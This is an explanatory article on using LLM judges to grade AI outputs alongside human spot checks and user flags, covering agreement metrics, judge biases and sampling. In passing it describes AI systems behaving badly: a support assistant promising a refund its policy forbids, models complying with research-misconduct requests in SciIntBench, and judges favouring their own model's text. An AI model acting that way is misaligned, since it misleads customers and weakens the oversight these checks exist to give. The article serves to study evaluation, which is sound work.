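# Human Spot Checks and User Flags Alongside LLM Judges

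## What do spot checks and user flags add to an LLM judge?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another AI system, the generator. Companies that run chatbots, support assistants and coding agents use judges because these products write far more than any staff could read. They often supplement the judge with spot checks and user flags. In a spot check, reviewers read a sample of responses chosen by the evaluating team. A user flag is a user's report that a response was bad, such as a thumbs-down or a complaint form. Both take up time that the judge is meant to save. The case for keeping them is that a judge makes mistakes, and people can't tell from its verdicts alone which ones are wrong.

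Software tests normally use a program to compare an output with the right answer. This works when a question has one right answer in one form, but even then it can go wrong. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grading program marked 96.12 wrong because the listed answer was 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed the faults and made the software around the model less restrictive, the score rose to 95%.

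Much of what people ask of a chatbot has no single right answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked chatbots to write an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. A few lines of code can check the letter, but it is hard to see how code could check whether the post is engaging or still makes sense after the rewrite. Older automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a response shares with a reference answer, so a good post about different beaches would score badly.

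### How a judge works

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) defines a judge as one model combined with one prompt. The prompt contains the criteria (the rubric), the response to grade and a request for a verdict in a fixed form. Changing the model or the prompt's wording creates a different judge, with its own error rates. Biskupski and Kleber tried five kinds of prompt and found that the best one depended heavily on the model.

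An invented prompt for a shop's support assistant might run like this:

> Check a reply from our support assistant. Fail it if it promises a refund that our policy does not allow; otherwise pass it. Our policy allows customers to return goods within 30 days of delivery. The customer wrote that some headphones had arrived six weeks ago and asked whether they could still be returned. The assistant replied: "Of course! I've started your return." Give your reason in one sentence, then write PASS or FAIL.

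The judge might return:

> The headphones arrived six weeks ago, outside the 30-day limit, yet the reply accepts the return. FAIL

Software then picks out the last word and records a judge flag, meaning a response the judge has marked as failing. The verdict needs a fixed form because a program has to read it. Biskupski and Kleber began with 37 models and dropped seven small ones that could not reliably produce output in the required format.

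Prompts in real use are longer. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide by the consultant Hamel Husain on hamel.dev, reproduces a judge prompt he built for the software company Honeycomb to grade database queries that an AI wrote from plain-English requests. The prompt includes a description of the query language, guidelines and three worked examples, each with a written critique. One example request asks for the slowest trace (the record of a single operation). According to the critique, the AI's query reports the longest duration over time without identifying the trace it belongs to, and the query is graded "bad".

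Both of these judges give a pass/fail verdict with a reason. Another common format is a single score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a template for rating a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In the pairwise format, the judge compares two responses to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This suits a team choosing between two versions of a generator, although the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of versions. It is less useful for a live product, where each customer gets one response and the team wants to know whether it was acceptable.

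A score can answer that question only once somebody has decided what a 6 means. *AI Evals* on hamel.dev, by Husain and Shreya Shankar, recommends pass/fail because people draw the line between a 3 and a 4 in different places and choose middle scores when a decision is hard. This advice comes from their consulting and teaching, and they present it as opinion. Pass/fail is also practical for spot checks because a reviewer can give the same kind of verdict as the judge, and the team can compare the two directly.

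Any of the formats can include a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten maths problems, showing a GPT-4 judge each pair of answers in both orders. The judge accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately first and added its solution to the prompt, the failures fell to 3. GPT-4 could often solve a problem but still accept a wrong solution it was shown.

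### The study that made judges popular

Zheng and colleagues published the first systematic study of grading with language models, which other researchers had already tried. Six models answered 80 two-part questions on writing, maths, coding and other subjects. GPT-4 then compared the answers in pairs, and so did 58 people, mostly graduate students. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human verdict 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. In a second comparison, using votes from visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, agreement was 87%. People now quote "over 80% agreement" as the figure for LLM judges.

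When the researchers counted ties, including cases where GPT-4's verdict changed after the answers swapped places, agreement on the 80 questions fell to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people. Guessing would give 50% without ties and 33% with them. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models being compared, from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

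The study gave good grounds for using a judge to rank chatbots, since the judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. It did not measure how many bad responses a judge lets through, and someone who prefers one answer to another may still find both unacceptable. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) summarises later research that also found pairwise judges to be biased towards longer answers and their own writing.

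### Flags, spot checks and moderation

Judge flags and user flags usually arrive after the user has read the response. Real-time moderation, which engineers often call guardrails, acts before then. It uses quick checks, such as lists of forbidden words or patterns that match personal data, to block a response or make the generator try again. According to hamel.dev, these checks usually have a few milliseconds to run, which rules out most LLM judges. A false alarm from a guardrail can keep a good response from the user, while one from a judge mostly wastes a reviewer's time.

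In a spot check, the team chooses which responses to read, so it can include ones that neither the judge nor any user has flagged. For example, a customer who gets a refund for headphones six weeks after delivery, against the shop's policy, is delighted and doesn't report the error. If the judge also misses it, the error will stay hidden until someone who knows the policy happens to read that conversation.

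Now suppose the headphones came last week and the customer is entitled to return them. The assistant gives the same reply, but a software fault prevents it from creating the return. The judge passes the reply because the text agrees with the policy, and a reviewer who sees only the text will probably pass it too. A week later, the customer is still waiting for a shipping label and knows something is wrong.

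Anthropic describes a similar trade-off. User feedback reveals problems the team didn't anticipate and provides real examples, but it is sparse and skewed towards severe failures, and users rarely explain what went wrong. Reading transcripts catches subtler faults that automated checks miss, but it is slow, coverage is patchy and reviewers get tired. A small random sample can also miss rare failures altogether, according to hamel.dev.

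Anthropic's guide compares the methods to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from safety engineering. When one method misses a failure, another may catch it, but they can also all miss the same one. If the assistant confidently gives a wrong answer that the user can't check, and the judge passes it, only a spot check can catch the error, and spot checks cover a small fraction of the traffic.

### Measuring a judge

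To know how far to trust an LLM judge, a team needs to compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts, which are called reference labels or gold labels. Suppose a product sends out 10,000 responses, of which 200 are bad, and for now that an expert has read every one. The judge flags 90% of the bad responses and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
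| Bad responses | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good responses | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The *catch rate* is the share of truly bad responses that the judge flags, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. Papers usually call it recall or sensitivity, but those that count a correct response as the positive case, such as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), call it specificity. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good responses that the judge flags, here 490 out of 9,800, or 5%.

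*Precision* is the share of the judge's flags that fall on bad responses. Here it is 180 out of 670, or about 27%. Nearly three in four flags are false alarms, even though the judge's two error rates look respectable, because good responses outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, and 5% of the good ones (490) is more than 90% of the bad ones (180). If half of the 10,000 responses were bad, the same judge would make 4,500 correct flags and 250 wrong ones, and its precision would be about 95%. A team can therefore learn little about precision on a product that seldom fails by measuring it on a test set with many failures.

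*Agreement* is how often two graders give the same verdict. The judge and the expert agree on 180 bad responses and 9,310 good ones, an agreement rate of 94.9%. A judge that passed everything would agree with the expert 98% of the time while catching none of the bad responses. hamel.dev reports agreement above 90% for the Honeycomb judge, but about half of the examples there were failures, so passing everything would have scored only about 50%.

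*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance. It asks how much two graders agree beyond what they would if each kept its overall share of flags but handed them out at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge flags 6.7% of responses and the expert 2%. Both would flag the same response by chance 0.067 × 0.02 = 0.1% of the time and both would pass it 0.933 × 0.98 = 91.4% of the time, so chance agreement is about 91.6%. Kappa is then (0.949 − 0.916) / (1 − 0.916), or about 0.40 with unrounded inputs. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance, which is what the judge that passes everything would get. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as fair and 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate on the scale in Eugene Yan's survey of the research, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*.

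Kappa still combines misses and false alarms into one number, and a team usually cares more about one than the other. Yan prefers to look at the two rates separately, and an older experiment in the survey shows why. When GPT-3.5 judged whether summaries were faithful to their source articles, it correctly passed more than 95% of the faithful ones but caught only 30% to 60% of the unfaithful ones. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but this pattern is easy to miss with any model if only overall agreement is reported.

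### What the judge's output leaves out

All these measures need the expert's labels. Without them, the team has only the bottom row of the table: 670 flags and 9,330 passes, each with a plausible reason. The team can't tell from the output which passes are the 20 misses or which flags are the 490 false alarms. A much worse situation could produce the same totals. If 1,000 responses were bad, and the judge caught 40% of them and wrongly flagged 3% of the other 9,000, it would also produce 400 + 270 = 670 flags, but it would pass 600 bad responses instead of 20.

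The share of responses the judge flags is also a poor estimate of the generator's failure rate. In the running example it is 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%. A team can correct the estimate if it knows the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate, but *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* stresses that those rates have to come from human labels.

Reading the responses a judge flagged reveals its false alarms but not its misses. To find misses, people have to read responses the judge passed or hear from users who received them. With 20 misses among 9,330 passes, a reviewer picking at random would find roughly one in every 470 responses, so the size and choice of the sample matter a good deal.

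In one company's own product, human reviewers found many defects that an automated gate missed. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. They used conversations that a program generated from test scenarios, and the gate was supposed to mark the ones that failed. In one batch of 100 it marked none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In another batch the reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the gate had picked up two.

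These small numbers from one system do not give a general catch rate for LLM judges, because much of the fault lay in how the company had connected the parts. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, mostly at the step where the customer confirms an order. Its rubric covered only the user's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so the judge scored nearly all of these problems under tone of voice. The gate did not use the judge's scores and reacted only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule. The agent therefore appeared to have no defects in the gate's results, but reviewers found some when they read the full conversations.

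## Can an LLM judge replace human review?

The coffee company's judge had a rubric that left out working software, and its gate did not use the judge's scores. A team can fix both faults. The main argument for letting a judge work alone is that, with a clear rubric and a recent model, judges now agree with people on some tasks about as closely as people agree with each other.

### Where judges match people

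*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether language models help with research misconduct, such as inventing data or hiding unfavourable results, using 21,600 responses from 16 models. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, classified each response to a misconduct request as refusing or complying. Three people independently labelled a sample of 1,000. Agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.857 for the GPT-5.5 judge and 0.868 for the Claude judge, compared with 0.852 to 0.894 between pairs of people.

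Other benchmarks from 2026 have similar results. In *EUDAIMONIA*, an LLM judge and six people decided whether examples showed particular kinds of undesirable AI behaviour. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* uses LLM judges to score the laws that models propose, and *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* uses one to filter out poor program-generated test questions.

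| Benchmark | What the judge decides | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa, people and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciIntBench | Whether a response refuses | 0.86–0.87 | 0.85–0.89 |
| EUDAIMONIA | Whether an example shows a given behaviour | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Scientific laws | Whether a submission is valid | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Graph reasoning | How good a generated question is (weighted kappa) | 0.88–0.89 | 0.90 |

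The comparison slightly favors the judge in the first and third rows. For those rows, the researchers compared the judge with a consensus of several people, which removes individual mistakes, but compared the people with one another. Even so, individual SciIntBench annotators agreed with the judges at 0.804 to 0.922, which is about the range of agreement between humans.

A judge can also read every response. In the running example of 10,000 responses, the judge catches 180 of the 200 bad ones. An expert who made no mistakes but only had time to read 500 random responses would find about ten. If we had to choose one of them to find as many bad responses as possible, the judge would be the much better choice.

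### The alternative annotator test

These figures don't settle how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test with a yes-or-no result. It compares the judge with each human reviewer in turn, to see which of them better represents the rest of the group:

1. At least three people independently label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 responses. The judge grades it too.
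2. The team sets one person aside, say Ana. For each response, it counts how many of the other people agree with Ana and how many agree with the judge.
3. It works out the share of responses on which the judge did at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. It subtracts an allowance, ε (epsilon), from Ana's share, because the judge is cheaper. A significance test then checks whether the judge's share is reliably above Ana's reduced share.
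5. It repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose Ana and two other experts each label 100 responses, and we compare Ana's labels and the judge's with those of the other two experts. Ana and the judge are equally close on 80 responses, Ana is closer on 12 and the judge is closer on 8. Ties count for both, so Ana's share is 92% and the judge's is 88%. Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 20 percentage points for experts, which lowers Ana's share to 72%, and the judge wins comfortably. For crowd workers they recommend 10 points, which would lower Ana's share to 82%. The judge's six-point lead would then be too small to be statistically significant on 100 responses.

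The same verdicts can pass or fail depending on the allowance. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3, and nearly every model failed below 0.05. They argue that experts warrant the larger allowance because they cost more and are more reliable. That is reasonable, but it means a judge can trail an expert by almost 20 percentage points and still count as a replacement. A team should choose the allowance before it sees the results, and should consider the consequences of mistakes as well as the cost of experts.

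Calderon and colleagues first applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets, with mixed results. With plain prompts, no model passed on the MT-Bench data, which come from the same study as the "over 80% agreement" figure. Most of those answers had only about two human labels each, which may have been too few for the test to show a pass. With the best choice of model and prompt, at least one judge passed on nine of the ten datasets.

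A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), works when different people have labelled different responses. It draws three human labels for each response, replaces one with the judge's, and measures whether agreement within the group falls. It repeats this on many random resamples of the data. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by a tenth. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so agreement may fall to 0.56.

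Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of the 201 combinations tested. Using each judge's best prompt raised this to 95, or 47%. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on datasets about persuasion, hate speech or loneliness. Judges can fail even on tasks where people largely agree. On loneliness, people agreed with each other at 0.90, but replacing one of them with the best judge cut agreement to 0.61.

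For one dataset of photographs, the researchers also had correct labels. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompt, nine were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed the test. The other 36 were less accurate, and all failed. This is good evidence that the test picks out accurate judges when people are mostly right.

### What a pass allows

A pass justifies using the judge in place of one more reviewer from the same pool, for the same kind of response and the same criterion. It doesn't guarantee that the reviewers in that pool are good. If a company tests its judge against contractors who don't know the refund policy, the judge only has to match the contractors to pass. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend using experts, testing each domain separately, and publishing how well the human reviewers agreed. Omar and colleagues found that even random answers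 could pass their version of the test when human agreement was below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

Neither version can detect a mistake that the reviewers and the judge share. If three reviewers and a judge all pass the reply about the headphone return that never went through, they agree perfectly even though all four are wrong.

Rare failures cause another problem. A random sample of 100 responses from the running example would contain about two bad ones. Suppose three experts label all 100 correctly and the judge approves every response. The judge then trails each expert by two percentage points, which is well inside the allowance, so it passes the original test without catching any bad responses.

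Calderon and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of summaries, where people had given the top score for consistency 89% of the time. The only model to pass on that criterion was Mistral 7B, one of the weakest they tried, because it also gave the top score most of the time. They suggest giving the rarer labels more weight. The newer version is better protected because it corrects agreement for chance. With the same 100 responses, replacing one expert with the judge that passes everything would cut agreement from 1 to about 0.5, and the judge would fail. A team that wants to know how many bad responses its judge misses still has to measure the catch rate directly, on a sample with enough bad responses in it.

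### Are people a fair standard?

Some researchers think this approach overestimates human reviewers. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that human annotators often disagree, overlook small errors in long answers and favour answers that match their own false beliefs. They propose testing judges for consistency, which needs no human labels.

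Their test has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. The judge compares each pair in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. One score is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. The other is how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change to produce a coherent ranking, where a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

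On complex tasks, people were inconsistent on about a third of pairs, and between six and seven of their 30 verdicts would have had to change to make them consistent. If people don't judge consistently, their labels are an unreliable standard for other judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the best judges in the study, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

A consistent judge can be consistently wrong. A judge that always picks the longer answer would score perfectly on both measures, because its verdicts would never change with the order of the answers and its rankings would always be coherent. Feng and colleagues did find that, across 13 models, the more consistent judges tended to be more accurate on two established benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89. But at least one of those benchmarks relies on human labels, so the researchers still needed people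 to show that consistency was a useful substitute for human judgment. A correlation across models also doesn't show whether a particular shop's judge applies its refund policy correctly.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly conclude that evaluating with models can add uncertainty unless it is grounded in human checks or in the task itself. Consistency tests are still worth running because they take little effort and a judge that fails one is clearly unreliable, though a judge that passes may be unreliable too. Because human labels are also unreliable, it helps to have several people label the difficult cases and discuss them. Careful organisation can reduce reviewers' other weaknesses.

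### Position, length and self-preference

Judges also make systematic errors, which matter more than random ones because they don't cancel out over thousands of responses.

Pairwise judges are subject to *position bias*. A language model's output depends on the whole prompt, so the order of the two answers can change the verdict even when it should be irrelevant. When Feng and colleagues swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs, the verdict failed to reverse as it should in 76% of them for Llama 3 8B, 44% for Qwen3 4B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These are small models, but stronger ones have the problem too when the answers are close in quality. Inconsistency roughly tripled when all six answers came from the same model.

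Feng and colleagues think the judge applies different standards to different pairs. When they had it write a rubric first, order-related inconsistency fell by 16%. Running each comparison in both orders reveals the remaining cases but doubles the number of judge calls. This check doesn't apply to a pass/fail judge that grades one response at a time.

*Length bias* can affect either kind of judge. A longer answer usually covers more points, so it looks more complete. Developers also train models partly on ratings from people who often like detail. A judge may therefore reward length even when the extra sentences are repetitive or wrong. A rubric that lists what the answer must contain should help, because it gives the judge something more specific to look for than general quality.

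*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour text from the same model, and it probably has two sources. A language model assigns high probability to text like its own, and may therefore rate it higher. A model that has learned something false may also write the claim as a generator and then accept it as a judge. Using another company's model as the judge deals with the first source, but helps with the second only if the two models have learned different things.

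On some tasks the bias is small. In SciIntBench, refusing is the right response to a request for misconduct. Meguimtsop and colleagues found that the GPT-5.5 judge recorded refusals from OpenAI's models 0.98 percentage points more often than the Claude judge did. For Anthropic's models the difference was 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. A one-point gap would hardly matter to most teams.

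Judging the quality of a long report is harder than judging a refusal, which leaves more room for bias. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. If a company used one of these models to both write and check its reports, even a mild self-preference could lead the model to approve work that the company's staff would send back.

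Adding a second LLM judge offers limited reassurance, because two judges can agree by making the same mistake. The two SciIntBench judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.942, higher than either judge's agreement with people, though the figure for the two judges comes from a different and larger sample. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of translation and grammar in many languages, the average correlation was also higher between two judges (about 0.83) than between a judge and a person (0.65).

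### When judges miss a successful repair

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this more directly by planting errors in good answers and checking whether a judge could recognise a successful repair. They took 500 difficult questions, mainly on software, maths and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then produced four flawed versions of each answer. One reversed a cause and its effect, one left out an essential detail, one replaced a name or number with a wrong one, and one inverted a logical condition. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive users loses its condition and deletes every user.

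Gemini 3 Flash also wrote user-style feedback explaining how to fix each error. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B, which the researchers call the large and small models, each revised every flawed answer twice, once with the feedback and once without it. The researchers gave the feedback to a checker running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which decided whether each revision had fixed the error. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pieces of real user feedback from chatbot conversations.

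Gemini 3.1 Pro then acted as an ordinary pairwise judge, given the question and the two revisions but not the feedback. For the large model's planted errors, it preferred the revision made without feedback in 38% of cases and the one made with feedback in 27%, and called the rest ties. Preferring the revision made without feedback may be reasonable, because both revisions had often fixed the error and the judge could choose on other grounds. So the researchers picked out the decisive cases, in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem.

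| Errors and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Decisive cases | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted, small | 42.7% | 77.9% | 574 | 80.9% |
| Real, large | 70% | 89% | 215 | 34% |
| Real, small | 26% | 53% | 274 | 54% |

The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as a failure, so picking one of the three verdicts at random would score 33%. Even so, 54.6% is poor when only one of the two answers contains a known error.

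The judge could detect such errors in simpler comparisons. When it compared the original answers with flawed versions that were otherwise almost identical, it preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. The revised answers differed in many other ways, and revisions made without feedback contained more changes of tone, formatting and structure. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge was rewarding these changes and overlooking the error.

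Gemini 3 Flash was also less accurate on errors it found harder to fix. When it judged the small model's decisive cases, it chose correctly 87.7% of the time if it could fix the error without help, and 72.2% if it had needed the feedback. Qwen3 8B got 67.6% right when it judged its own revisions, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 81% of the same cases right. A stronger judge therefore helps, but a company that already uses the best available model as its generator has no stronger model to use as a judge.

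Even vague feedback helped. In a smaller run with 400 planted errors for each model, the researchers told the models only that the answer was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys. The large model's success rate rose from 86.3% to 89.7% and the small model's from 49.2% to 59.5%. Unlike feedback from real users, who are sometimes mistaken, this feedback was always right.

The 34% figure for real conversations is the most dramatic but the least reliable. People checked a sample of the checker's decisions about what had been fixed, and agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors but 0.24 for real feedback, the latter based on 63 examples. Since the checker selected the 215 cases counted as decisive, many of them may not belong in that group, and the judge may have been right in some.

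The planted-error result is much stronger, but it has a milder form of the same problem. Only 205 of the 2,000 flawed answers produced a decisive case for the large model. If the checker had wrongly failed 3% of the successful revisions made without feedback, those errors would account for about 50 of the 205. The study also used Gemini models to plant the errors and as the large reviser and judge, so some of the effect may be specific to that family. A first trial with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B found an effect in the same direction.

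A human reviewer would not have solved the problem either. The researchers tried having people compare the pairs and found it too hard, because the answers were long and covered so many subjects. A user who has run the command and lost the accounts doesn't need expertise in the subject to know the answer was bad. The study is good evidence that users sometimes know what a judge can't work out from the text. But the 54.6% figure comes from unusually hard cases and shouldn't be read as a judge's accuracy on everyday responses.

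### Judging research ideas

Judges do worse still when quality depends on experience and foresight. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

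The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one stuck to the question. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

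People found the task hard too. Their estimated agreement was 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% after they talked and the team kept only the confident judgments, and to 77% after the team also removed the close calls. A single quick human label would therefore have been of little use here. Human review was useful because several people explained their reasons to one another, and some of their disagreements turned out to be misreadings.

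### What one agreement figure hides

Agreement between LLM judges and humans can vary between the criteria in a single rubric, as it does between tasks. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) covers chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Its seven criteria include whether a reply validates a delusion and whether it fails to refer the person for help. Overall kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for a Gemini judge, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. On individual criteria, it ranged from 0.34 for Kimi to 1.00 for Gemini. An average alone doesn't show which kind of harmful reply a judge is likely to miss.

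Calderon and colleagues found a similar split in images of skin lesions. Every model passed their test on colour, such as whether a lesion had a bluish glow, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. An overall pass could hide this weakness in judging shape.

A judge's reliability can also depend on the language. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) examines how consistent judges are with themselves and with one another. The judges' verdicts were fairly stable on whether a response refused a request, but much less so on cultural sensitivity. In one set of results for Hindi, raw agreement was 93% but chance-corrected agreement was only 0.14 because, as with the judge that passes everything, nearly all the agreement came from one very common verdict.

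The choice of judge can also change the verdict. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) predicted that every pair of judges would agree at least 85% of the time on whether an answer had raised a safety concern, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed 77% of the time. At least one of these two leading models must have been wrong in the other 23% of cases.

In medicine, agreement between LLM judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%, according to the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026). The median is of little use to a hospital, which needs to know where its own task falls in that range.

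Even a figure for the right criterion can mislead if the test set has a different mix of good and bad responses from live traffic. The judge in the running example has a kappa of 0.40 on live traffic, where 2% of responses are bad. On a test set in which half the responses are bad, the same catch rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 5% would give 92.5% agreement with the expert. Chance agreement would be 50%, so kappa would be (0.925 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.85. The higher share of bad responses alone would move the judge from fair to excellent on the common scale for kappa.

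This affects how to interpret the benchmarks at the start of this section. In SciIntBench, models refused between 28% and 79% of misconduct requests, depending on how openly the request was worded, so both verdicts were common. A judge with a kappa of 0.86 there could have a much lower kappa on a product that rarely fails.

*M-GATE* deliberately used a balanced sample, with similar numbers of low, middling and high scores, although most real scores were near the top. The paper describes this as a harder test than live scoring. That is probably true for exact agreement, since a judge can do well on live traffic by giving nearly everything a high score. The claim is doubtful for correlation, which the paper also reports, because correlation usually falls when most scores are close together, as they are in live traffic.

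### Where a judge alone is defensible

Relying on the judge alone makes most sense when the answer is in the text and people rarely disagree about it. A judge can check whether a response refused a request, whether a review is positive or whether an email mentions the cancellation fee. It can also compare a reply with a policy or reference answer in the prompt. The shop's judge could check by itself whether a reply promises a refund outside the 30-day limit if the delivery date is in the prompt, but not whether the assistant had actually created the return.

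A judge can also work alone when single errors do little harm. Someone generating thousands of practice questions can tolerate a filter that rejects a few good ones or accepts a few dull ones. A judge can also handle an early comparison of two chatbots that are far apart in quality, where Zheng and colleagues found that judges agreed almost completely with people. But if two versions are nearly equal, a small bias towards longer answers could decide the result.

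In all these cases, people still have to label some responses at the start to show that the judge works on this criterion and this traffic. They also have to check the judge again when the product or the model changes. The number of labels needed depends largely on how rare bad responses are.

An LLM judge shouldn't be the final check on medical advice, on code that could delete a customer's data, or on work that its own model wrote and only an expert could assess. A missed error in these cases can do serious harm, and the judge is most likely to miss the errors that the generator couldn't avoid.

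## How many responses should people check, and which ones?

A team may read responses to estimate how often the generator fails, for example before releasing a new version, or to find failures that somebody can fix. These aims need different samples. In the running example, where 200 of 10,000 responses are bad, an expert will find about 27 bad responses in 100 judge flags and about two in 100 random responses. The flags are therefore the better place to find failures to fix, but 27% would be far too high an estimate of the product's failure rate. The random sample gives about the correct rate, 2%.

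Researchers who test models before release make the same distinction. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) notes that methods for allocating a limited testing budget usually aim to estimate overall performance efficiently. The paper instead seeks a rule for choosing which prompts to test more deeply for hidden failures.

For a plain random sample, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of bad responses and n is the number that people read. At a failure rate of 2%, a margin of two percentage points takes about 190 readings, one point takes about 750, and half a point takes about 3,000. Total traffic hardly matters, so a product with ten times as many users needs about the same number of readings. Still, 750 expert readings is a lot of work to learn only that the failure rate is between about 1% and 3%. The judge has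 already graded all 10,000 responses, and several methods use its verdicts to reduce the human work.

### Correcting the judge's count

The judge flags some bad responses and some good ones, so

flag rate = catch rate × bad rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − bad rate)

Solving for the bad rate gives

bad rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the running example this is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%, which matches the true rate. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It fails when the catch rate equals the false-alarm rate, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out, because the number of flags then doesn't depend on the number of bad responses.

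The trouble is that a team never knows the two rates exactly. Small errors in the false-alarm rate make a large difference:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected bad rate |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3.1% |
| 5% (true) | 2.0% |
| 6% | 0.8% |
| 7% | −0.4% |

An error in the catch rate matters much less than an error in the false-alarm rate. Assuming a catch rate of 80% instead of 90% moves the estimated failure rate only to 2.3%. But 98% of the responses are good, so each extra percentage point in the false-alarm rate adds 98 flags, and the judge makes only 180 correct ones. Labelling 500 good responses would give an estimated false-alarm rate of about 5% ± 1.9 points, a range that covers nearly the whole table. Getting within half a point would take about 7,300 labelled responses, and a team with time to read that many could count the failures directly.

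Researchers had the same problem with antibody surveys in 2020. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticized the formula in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* for often giving negative rates and treating the test's accuracy as known. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* describes a survey in Santa Clara County, California, whose test probably gave false positives for 0.2% to 1.2% of uninfected people. One reanalysis estimated that 0% to 2.1% of residents had been infected.

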